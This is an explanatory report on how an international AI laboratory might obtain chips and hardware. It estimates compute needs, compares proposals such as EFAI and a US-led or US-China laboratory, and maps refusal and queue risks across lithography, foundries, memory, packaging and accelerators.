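# Chips and hardware supply for an international AI laboratory

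## What is an international AI laboratory, and what hardware does it run on?

An international AI laboratory is an institution that several states fund and oversee to develop advanced AI models. No such laboratory yet builds the most capable models, and private companies in the United States and China do nearly all of that work. In recent years, researchers and some governments have proposed pooling money, scientists and computers across borders to build such models. Their favourite precedent is CERN, the European particle-physics organisation founded in 1954, which Chatham House describes as both an international institution and a laboratory.

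An AI laboratory runs on specialised chips, and on the memory, machines and electrical equipment around them. A few companies make this hardware, and a few governments license its export. Besides a treaty and a budget, the founders therefore need a supply of hardware for as long as the laboratory runs. They have to obtain it from firms with other customers, under export licences from governments that may regard the laboratory as a rival.

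### Building models, as opposed to supervising them

Many proposals for international AI bodies don't include a laboratory. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). This institution would not train AI models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists four types of institution, and at least two of them, a commission that builds expert consensus and an organisation that sets standards, could also work without an AI model of their own.

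Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, defines a "CERN for AI" as the pooling of many countries' and companies' resources in a single civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites. Because such a laboratory develops models, it needs enough computing to train them, whereas a standards body needs only enough to examine models that others have trained.

Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so states gain by sharing that cost. Inference costs grow with use, and each country can pay for its own.

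### Three possible laboratories

Who joins decides most of what follows, because membership determines which governments can say no to a shipment.

A laboratory without the United States would unite middle powers (sometimes called "bridge powers"), which have real AI resources but too few to sustain frontier development alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues make the fullest case for such a laboratory in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). They argue that if these states rely on American or Chinese models, the suppliers can cut them off, degrade the service or copy their data, but if they hold back from using those models, they fall behind economically and militarily. A partnership that trains its own models would avoid both problems, provided it could reach the frontier.

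Europe has since taken a smaller step in this direction. On 2 December 2026 France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that its founders expect to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. The United States is not a member, but according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, one of the founding partners is AMD, an American chip designer.

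In a US-led laboratory, the United States is the largest member and allies join it. An example is "Intelsat for AGI", proposed in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the treaty organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s, with the United States holding most of the votes. Forethought would give founding seats to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because chips cannot be made without them. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) had earlier noted that the United States depends on allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. Forethought describes its plan as work in progress and "almost certainly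 off-base in the specifics".

The remaining case is a laboratory that includes China. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one merging into a single laboratory, OpenSeek. They argue that if both powers always have access to the world's best model, neither can use a lead in AI to dominate the other, and neither has a reason to strike before it falls too far behind. They want both governments to put their AI investment into the joint laboratory and to split the computing for inference roughly equally.

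These cases can overlap. Forethought leaves China off the list of founders but encourages it to join later as an ordinary member. If China joined, a US-led laboratory would also include China, and any restriction on sending chips to China would become a problem within the laboratory.

### From a chip design to a running machine

The central piece of equipment is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes such chips as specialised for parallel computation, meaning they carry out many simple operations at once. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind that Nvidia sells.

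Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD design a chip by laying out billions of transistors with specialised software, which produces a set of files. Nvidia and AMD do not manufacture their own chips, so they send the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

The foundry prints the design onto a disc of silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Lithography is a repeated step in the longer process of fabrication. The foundry deposits a layer of material, prints a pattern, etches away the excess, and repeats these steps for weeks or months until the disc holds dozens of finished processors.

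A processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. Without memory this fast, the processor would sit idle most of the time, waiting for data. Other companies make HBM in separate factories. The accelerator works only after advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base, with far denser connections than a circuit board allows.

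Server makers combine several accelerators with ordinary processors, cooling and network links in one machine. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an American think tank's study of national AI projects, names HPE, Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo as server makers, and Cisco as a supplier of the networking that lets thousands of machines work on one calculation.

Finally, the servers need a building with a great deal of electricity. In *The Moonshot*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) estimates that a middle-power laboratory with about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation accelerators would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power and $275 to $300 billion for chips and data centres. That is nearly 2 kilowatts and somewhat under $100,000 per accelerator. He warns that his numbers might be off by a lot, though he trusts the order of magnitude. Grid connections can take longer than construction, so Carnegie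 Endowment (2026) recommends supporting clean on-site generation until the grid is ready.

The hardware supply chain ends in compute, the capacity to train and run models. Each stage depends on the one before it, and a stage where one or a few suppliers can stop everyone downstream is a chokepoint. ASML's machines are the standard example. A laboratory never deals with ASML when it orders servers, but the current accelerators in those servers could not be made without ASML's machines.

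### Owning, renting and receiving in kind

Few proposals rely on a single way of getting compute. The usual plan is to start with whatever is available and buy the rest.

Owning means that the laboratory or its members buy accelerators and install them in data centres under their own jurisdiction. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to end up here: it should minimise its use of compute that stands in non-member states or belongs to foreign companies. Ownership gives the most control and takes the longest. It also leaves the purchase itself exposed. In a footnote, Abecassis and colleagues concede that access to sufficient computing power in practice means "U.S.-produced GPUs", and in another that their estimate of Europe's future capacity assumes continued access to hardware that US companies largely sell. ("U.S.-produced" is loose, given that a foundry in Taiwan does most of the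 producing.)

Renting is quicker because the data centre already exists, but it is expensive. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single large cluster from xAI, another American developer. He would still have his project rent whatever it could find so that researchers have computing power from the first day. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a start but warn against continuing to rely on it, because a foreign provider might read the laboratory's data and algorithms, tamper with its models, or shut off access if relations worsen. They add that better security built into the hardware could make it much harder for a provider to take advantage of physically holding the machines.

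In-kind supply means that members contribute computing time or whole machines instead of money. EFAI intends to begin this way, and its seven states are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public infrastructure. The annual total equals about 11,400 GPUs running without a break, or a little under half of Jupiter, the German supercomputer, which Abecassis and colleagues put at 24,000 GPUs. Libnanews points out that the usefulness of these hours will depend on which machines the states offer and whether they can group enough processors together for the most demanding experiments. Ten thousand GPUs in one hall are better suited to such experiments than a thousand in each of ten countries, though both provide the same number of hours.

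In-kind supply has two more weaknesses. First, members can only give the hardware they have, and public machines are built on government schedules. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027, but the EU opened its call for seven of them only in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Second, members can withdraw what they contribute. Leicht expects the US to tempt individual states out of any coalition that excludes it, and proposes that members commit most of their resources in advance, in a form they cannot take back if they defect.

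### Four ways for supply to fail

People who worry about hardware often talk about being "cut off", which can mean at least four events with different causes and remedies.

Refusal is the simplest, since a government only has to forbid the sale. Leicht thinks Washington could very easily do this to a middle-power laboratory, because there are enough American buyers to absorb the chips, the legal authorities are in place and the supply runs through one American firm. He thinks two things might hold Washington back. Nvidia likes having many customers and has influence with the current administration, and officials would have to believe the project could succeed before they bothered to stop it. Allies could also refuse to supply the United States. Forethought lists withholding GPUs and EUV machines among the threats they could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone.

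Even without a ban, a supplier can delay a laboratory's valid order by serving other customers first. Leicht suggests that Nvidia might not have enough chips for all of its premium customers, and Forethought counts priority access to chips among the main things that a US-led laboratory could offer Washington. Giving one customer priority makes others wait. Delay is hard to challenge because there is no decision to appeal and often no one to blame. A laboratory trying to catch up with an advancing frontier may lose as much from a two-year wait as from a ban.

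Withdrawal happens after delivery, when a landlord ends the lease or a vendor stops providing software updates and spare parts. The event that prompted Leicht's essay was a withdrawal, although of a model rather than chips. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity, and users in allied countries lost it as a side effect. Leicht notes that the analogy is imperfect, since chips are not directly harmful in the way that a frontier model can be. But a chip customer can also lose access through a decision that had nothing to do with that customer.

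A laboratory's hardware becomes obsolete if it is not replaced, even if the machines keep working and nobody takes hostile action after the first delivery. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware of the world's leading AI cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, though they tell readers to treat these figures with caution. On those figures, a laboratory that matched the leader in 2025 and then bought nothing would own roughly a seventh of the leader's hardware by value in 2028, before accounting for newer chips being better.

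The supply risks a laboratory faces depend on how it gets its compute. A laboratory that rents compute leaves chip purchases to its provider but is highly vulnerable to having its access withdrawn. One that owns its hardware is harder to cut off but needs approval for a new sale with each generation of chips. One that uses its members' supercomputers gets hardware that has already been imported, but how quickly that hardware is replaced depends on funding from seven finance ministries.

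At a conference in Paris in early December 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

### Enough hardware for what?

A laboratory is viable, as far as hardware goes, if it has steady access to enough current hardware for its stated aim. Withdrawal makes access unsteady, refusal and delay leave the laboratory with too little hardware, and obsolescence leaves it with hardware that is no longer current. How much each problem matters depends on the aim.

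All three named proposals aim for a laboratory at the frontier. OpenSeek has to be the best laboratory in the world, because otherwise each power would suspect the other of keeping a better model at home and the arrangement would collapse. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project has a big enough lead to slow down when it needs to. Abecassis and colleagues say that even a partnership that missed the frontier would be worth something, since it would leave behind trained people, datasets and infrastructure. Leicht disagrees, arguing that a second-best model would not protect anybody if America withheld its best ones, and that importing would be cheaper if America did not. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Abecassis and colleagues also hold that only frontier-competitive models would free members from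 the choice between dependency and weakness.

A laboratory for safety research can in principle manage with much less hardware, depending on the experiments its researchers want to run. If they study small models, or models that others have released, they can use chips a generation or two old and accept late delivery. But safety research can also require a large hardware budget. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* makes trustworthy AI the laboratory's core mission and still proposes €35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing, because the plan is for Europe to build its own frontier models and make them trustworthy.

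Whether 11,400 GPUs would be enough for EFAI depends on its research aims. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory to work on frontier AI models. Libnanews lists models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and adds that the future management will choose the first programmes. For research of that sort, 11,400 GPUs might be a respectable start, but Leicht's figure for a serious attempt at the frontier is 3 million chips, about 260 times as many.

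## How much computing would it need, and how much could its members pool?

A training run of 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers) would be about a hundred times larger than the run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

### From operations to chips

To find the number of chips, divide the total operations by what one chip completes during the run:

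chips = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. A real run achieves only a share of that peak, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If utilisation is 40 percent, one H100 completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), so the run needs roughly 290,000 of them, or about 700 million GPU-hours. If the seven EFAI states put all five years of the GPU-hours they are considering into this one run, on chips as good as H100s, they would complete about 72 percent of it.

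The laboratory would need fewer chips if it used newer ones. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts mixed hardware into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate by the H100's. Epoch AI's cluster listings imply that one of Nvidia's later GB200 GPUs is worth about 2.5 H100s.

| Chip | Run of 100 days | Run of 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 290,000 | 145,000 |
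| GB200-type GPU | 116,000 | 58,000 |

Utilisation matters as much as the chip does. If it were 30 percent instead of 40, the first number in the table would rise to about 386,000. Lower precision would reduce that number, because an H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed in the example, but engineers would then have to stop rounding errors from spoiling the model.

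A laboratory can train a model with fewer chips by running them for longer, but the model then arrives later. Abecassis and colleagues use a historical trend in which the cost of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, if a laboratory extends its run by a hundred days, the cost of the largest runs rises by about 27 percent in that time.

### Experiments and serving

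The final training run uses only part of a laboratory's computing. Before it, researchers test ideas on smaller models, and many of the ideas fail. Afterwards, the laboratory also needs computing for inference, which means serving the model to its users.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve about a billion users. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

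A laboratory that always had a training run like the example under way would need 290,000 H100s for it. If it split its computing in OpenAI's proportions, it would also need at least 290,000 for experiments and 580,000 for serving, for a total of about 1.16 million. This estimate is rough because the proportions come from two different years and from one company with an enormous consumer business. But it is close to the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in December 2025.

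An international laboratory could manage with fewer chips. If it did one such run a year, the same chips would be free for experiments on the other 265 days. It could also leave serving the model to its members. Abecassis and colleagues take this approach, estimating only the computing needed for training and letting the members decide about deployment. Someone would still have to buy the chips for serving, and a government that joined to stop depending on foreign AI would gain little if it had nowhere to run the finished model.

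### Checking the proposals' estimates

In about 2024, the Centre for Future Generations calculated that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 GB200 "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip has two GPUs, so the total is 400,000 GPUs, or about a million H100 equivalents.

The total cost is €31.5 billion over three years. Of that, €13 billion pays for the superchips, €5 billion for the links between them and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment. A staff of 3,000 costs €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion.

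With a million H100 equivalents, the laboratory would have ranked fourth in computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for that December are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic and just under a million for Meta's frontier laboratory, all with wide margins of error. But OpenAI quadrupled its computing in 2024 and again in 2025, so the laboratory would have had to keep buying chips to keep its place.

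The money looks less adequate than the chip count. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, while the Centre's plan averages €10.5 billion a year for all its spending. Hardware also seems to cost more than the Centre assumed. Its plan allows about €61,000 per GPU for chips, links and buildings, whereas Leicht's estimate implies $92,000 to $100,000. At Leicht's prices, the same 400,000 GPUs would cost $37 to $40 billion, excluding researchers' salaries and electricity.

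Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of the leading cluster by taking the cost of the hardware that xAI used for its Grok 3 model in 2025 and multiplying it by 1.9 for each later year, which gives $5.7 billion for 2026 and $20.6 billion for 2028. For the leading training run, they start from $480 million and reach $6.6 billion in 2028. These figures are for one cluster and one run, and a leading developer may pay for several in a year.

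The cluster projections by Abecassis and colleagues already look low. Epoch AI lists a Microsoft and OpenAI site near Atlanta, planned for 2026, with about 300,000 GPUs and $13 billion of hardware, more than double the projection for that year. It also lists xAI's plan for 550,000 GPUs in 2026 at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. At Atlanta's price per chip, that hardware would cost around $24 billion, more than the 2028 projection. Both entries describe plans, and Epoch inferred the Atlanta chip count from the site's power supply, so the exact excess is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues also give higher forecasts, including $10 to $100 billion for a cluster in 2028, and that range now seems safer for budgeting.

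### How much computing do the members have?

Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100 equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined. Taken at face value, the last figure is very low for a laboratory without the United States. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom would need a full year to finish the example run, even if they devoted every chip they had to it.

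But the counts are far too low in absolute terms. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, estimates that the dataset they come from covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. The team finds clusters through news articles, press releases, research papers and lists of supercomputers, so it misses unannounced machines. It also rounds the specifications of Chinese systems and withholds their names. Pilz and colleagues still believe that the distribution is broadly representative, which makes their data a better guide to each country's share than to its total.

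Sales records give a better total. By January 2026, Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, had passed 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder. That is more than ten times the three counts above combined. The total has surely grown since, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025.

Estimates of Europe's share are fairly consistent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the EU's share at less than 5 percent. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's at roughly 5 percent and projects about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres there by the end of 2026. Five percent of 15 million is 750,000 H100 equivalents, enough for two and a half of the example runs at once. So the hardware for a serious run probably exists in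 Europe, but the difficulty is who owns it and where it is located.

Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" about 75 percent of the world's AI computing, but the underlying data record where machines are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the same kind of data, warns that a machine's location doesn't determine who owns it or who can use it, since companies own machines abroad and rent them to customers anywhere. This is mostly bad news for a middle-power laboratory, because some of the 750,000 will belong to American cloud companies, and a European government can't contribute a data centre that it doesn't own.

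Europe's computing is also spread across smaller sites. The newsletter Silicon Continent argues that a 4.8 percent share would be enough to work close to the frontier if Europe concentrated it in a few facilities. But it finds that France is the only European country with any of the world's twenty largest data centres, and that France makes the list only because of sites still under construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together contain less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no major known concentration of AI chips in operation in Italy, South Korea or Australia, all plausible members.

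A US-led laboratory would not have this shortage. Three-quarters of 15 million is about 11 million H100 equivalents, and the example run would occupy under 3 percent of them. The big American sites are also large enough individually. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists 13 of them, with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents in total, so an average site could finish the run in five months. But the chips belong to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The US government could therefore offer a laboratory money, land and permits more easily than chips.

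China's contribution is harder to estimate. Epoch's cluster data put its share of world performance at 15 percent in May 2025. Europe 2031 puts its share at 11.5 percent measured in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work for the same electricity. If the world stock is 15 million H100 equivalents, China's share would be 2.25 million at 15 percent or 750,000 at 5 percent. Epoch's sales-based estimates leave out smuggled chips, so the 5 percent figure may be somewhat too low.

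### Europe's public machines

Governments can most easily contribute the computers they have already paid for. According to the June 2026 figures in State of AI's *Compute Index*, Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 GH200 chips, which are the same generation as the H100. xAI's first Colossus site has 200,000 chips of that generation. JUPITER alone would take more than three years to complete the example run.

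Adding the older public machines helps only to a limited extent. Before JUPITER, the Centre for Future Generations counted about 32,000 AI chips in the eight machines of EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers. Most of the chips came from earlier generations. Even if all of them matched an H100, the eight machines and JUPITER together would need 17 months, during which none of their scientific users could use them. Abecassis and colleagues expected France to add Alice Recoque, another machine of JUPITER's class, in 2026.

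The EU's larger plan, the AI gigafactories, has progressed slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recount that the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running around 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its call for proposals.

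The European Commission hopes to raise €30 billion through the call for bids that finally opened in July 2026, with up to €10 billion coming from the EU and national governments and the rest from private investors. But only about €1 billion is firm so far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The remaining €4 billion of EU money depends on a 2028–2034 budget that governments have yet to agree, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays reporting by another outlet. Public money would pay only for chips, so bidders would have to fund buildings, network connections, staff and electricity from other sources.

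The deadline for bids, originally 12 November 2026, has also moved. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission postponed it to 3 December and then to 4 February 2027, while El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December for one of the two lots. EuroHPC wants the sites to operate within 18 months of selection, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). If it selects the winners in early 2027, the sites should open in the second half of 2028.

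Seven sites with 100,000 GB200-type GPUs each would hold about 1.75 million H100 equivalents. That would transform Europe's position, but it is almost exactly what OpenAI was using in December 2025. The €30 billion budget also looks small for 700,000 GPUs. It comes to about €43,000 per GPU for chips and buildings together, well below even the Centre for Future Generations' figure.

An international laboratory would not get all of this capacity. EuroHPC and 18 member states plan to buy computing time at the sites, and the owners will want to sell the rest. The tender calls for an even split between training models and running them. This worries bidders, because industry experts quoted by Fakti.bg put demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent running. They say very few companies want to rent computing to train their own models. The laboratory might therefore be a welcome customer,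 because it would need the training capacity that bidders expect to have trouble selling.

### Why pooled chips are worth less than their sum

If ten countries each contributed 29,000 H100s, they could in theory do the example run in a hundred days, but it would actually take longer, perhaps much longer.

In a large training run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the data. After every step, the groups combine their corrections to the model, and none can start the next step until this exchange is finished. Very fast links keep the wait short inside a data centre, but between countries it can take up most of the training time.

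If a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and each takes two bytes, one full exchange of corrections sends 2 terabytes. That takes 160 seconds on a line that carries 100 gigabits a second, and 1.6 seconds on a line a hundred times faster. If the calculation in each step takes ten seconds, chips sit idle 94 percent of the time on the slower line and 14 percent on the faster one. Engineers can reduce the loss by compressing the corrections, sending them while the next calculation runs, or letting each site work alone for many steps between exchanges. With the last method, the copies of the model drift apart, which can make the finished model worse.

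Researchers disagree about how much a laboratory would lose by splitting its chips between sites, even with these techniques. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that spreading them over every participating country would waste an unacceptable amount of public money. It would accept at most five campuses, joined by very fast links. Abecassis and colleagues call the advantage of concentration "marginal", and expect members to network data centres across borders for the early, most expensive stage of training. Their example is a collaboration between the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol, in which separate centres contribute to one training process while keeping their own data. The collaboration shows that the method works between two countries, but not what it would cost in a run on hundreds of thousands of chips.

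The Centre's caution seems wiser for planning, because the result of the formula at the start depends heavily on utilisation. If distance cuts utilisation from 40 percent to 20, the members need 580,000 H100s instead of 290,000. The gigafactory programme may provide a practical test. ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* describes a bid to connect existing sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries and train frontier models on them.

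Mixed hardware causes a similar loss. Among the older EuroHPC machines, LUMI uses AMD chips, Leonardo uses Nvidia A100s and MareNostrum 5 uses Nvidia H100s. If a laboratory combined 10,000 H100s with 10,000 GB200-type GPUs and gave every chip the same amount of work, the newer chips would finish early and sit idle, so the equivalent of 35,000 H100s would do the work of 20,000. Engineers can recover much of this loss by giving the faster chips more work, but this is harder when the chips also differ in memory or come from different manufacturers and so need different software.

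Public supercomputers already serve climate scientists, physicists and small companies, who have been promised time on them. A laboratory can often use the hours they leave free for small experiments. But a final training run needs the whole machine for months, so the minister who contributed it would have to tell the other users to wait.

These losses fall mainly on the final run. An experiment on a small model fits inside one data centre, as does a copy of a finished model answering questions. Ten national machines can therefore run ten sets of experiments, or serve ten countries, with hardly any traffic between them, and it matters little if some of the chips are old. Only the largest runs need a big campus, and even that doesn't have to be enormous. One of the Centre's five campuses, with 40,000 superchips, would finish the example run in about 145 days.

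Abecassis and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with a few core facilities and other contributions spread among the members. They want fewer core facilities than member states, so most governments would be paying for a very expensive machine in another country.

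## Where in the supply chain could it be refused or kept waiting?

The members' own machines are too few and too scattered for frontier training, so a laboratory would have to buy most of its core campuses' chips new. Its order could be a small share of the market. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* cites a forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, that manufacturers will ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. If the laboratory took delivery that year, the 400,000 GPUs in the Centre for Future Generations' plan would be 1.5 percent of that total, and Leicht's 3 million would be 11.5 percent.

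A government could refuse the laboratory's order, or suppliers could delay it. In the table, "refusal" marks a stage where one government could stop supply, and "queue" marks a stage where buyers wait for scarce output.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Substitute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All | None | Refusal |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Most of the market | Few for the finest chips | Refusal |
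| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70% of contract chipmaking in 2025 | Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US), after a redesign | Queue, with refusal possible |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Nearly all; SK Hynix over half in 2025 | None at scale | Queue |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 86% of high-end accelerators (2027 forecast) | ASE (Taiwan), Amkor and Intel (US) | Queue |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | Nvidia over half of AI computing | Mostly other American chips | Refusal and queue |
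| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista, Cisco (US) | Divided | Several makers | Queue for some parts |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Dell, HPE, Supermicro (US); Lenovo (China) | Divided | Many makers | Low |
| Transformers | Hitachi Energy (Switzerland, Japanese-owned), Siemens Energy (Germany), GE Vernova (US), HD Hyundai (South Korea) | Divided | Many makers, all busy | Queue |
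| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi (Japan) | Most of the market | Smaller engines, other power sources | Queue |
| Critical materials | Refiners in China | Nearly all primary gallium, about 90% of refined rare earths | Slow to build | Refusal |

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, conclude that almost no country could own this whole supply chain, and recommend that governments map their dependencies layer by layer and spread them over several partners. They rank the EU as a leader in every layer of AI except computing hardware. This fairly describes a European laboratory's position, although ASML, which makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips, is Dutch.

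### Machines and foundries

A Dutch refusal to sell lithography machines would affect a laboratory only through the foundry. TSMC's existing machines would keep working for some time, and the eventual shortage would affect all of its customers. Cutting off lithography is therefore a clumsy way to stop one laboratory, unless that laboratory tries to build its own chip factory.

An EUV machine typically takes a year or more from order to delivery, and TSMC keeps raising its equipment plans. TSMC executive Cliff Hou said that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

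The immediate problem at the foundry is the queue. Chen (2026) writes in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced processes were short of capacity late in the third quarter of 2026. Her supply-chain sources say that Nvidia and Apple dominate that capacity, though Amazon's chip unit has recently gained a larger share. TSMC is adding plants, but not quickly. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives start dates of early 2027 for one in Tainan, the third quarter of 2027 for one in Arizona, and the first half of 2028 for another in Tainan.

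Customers who want more than their allocation may be able to pay for it. Tom's Hardware relays reports that TSMC is considering price rises of 5 to 10 percent for advanced wafers in 2027. With premiums for extra capacity, some customers' costs could rise by up to 25 percent. A chip designer could instead go to Samsung or Intel, but would have to adapt its design to a different process, which can easily take a year or more.

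### Memory and packaging

Memory has the longest queue in the chain. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has sold out of it until 2029, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). Its long-term agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, cover more than half of its total production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030, as Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) also reports.

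SK Hynix has an interest in telling investors that high prices will last, but Nvidia, which pays those prices, gives a similar account. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected them to get worse in 2027. She told investors that these conditions would reduce Nvidia's profit margin, which a company would be unlikely to say if it weren't true.

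Packaging is tight too, though capacity there is growing faster. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware put the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's process for joining processors to memory, at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. DIGITIMES expects customers to want an average of 180,000 a month in 2027. If capacity rose steadily from 106,000 to 227,000 over the year, it would average about 167,000, slightly less than demand. That assumes the new tools arrive on time. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. Testing also takes longer with each generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as its earlier Hopper chips, and Rubin, the newest, could take seven times as long.

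Other customers have reserved much of the capacity that could substitute for TSMC's packaging. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor together to reach about 65,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, under a third of TSMC's target, and attributes their growth mainly to two server processors from AMD and Nvidia. Intel has a rival process, EMIB, which Amazon plans to use for some of its accelerators in 2027 and Google in 2028. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, hinted that he would help customers whom Intel failed to supply.

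A laboratory's chip supplier orders the memory and packaging, so the laboratory can get chips only as fast as its supplier gets those parts. This favours the biggest chip designer, even when the buyer would prefer a different one. A small designer with no memory contract cannot deliver before a competitor with a five-year contract, even if the small designer's chip is much better.

### Accelerators, networks and servers

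Nvidia said in August 2026 that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through its fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Its customers' forecasts implied that sales would double that year, but Nvidia could promise growth of only about 70 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that it has since raised this to 75 percent. If the demand forecast still holds, that growth would meet seven-eighths of demand.

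If Nvidia spread that shortage evenly, every customer would get seven-eighths of its order, which would be manageable for a laboratory. The danger is that Nvidia fills the orders of customers with older contracts in full and leaves newcomers to absorb the whole shortage.

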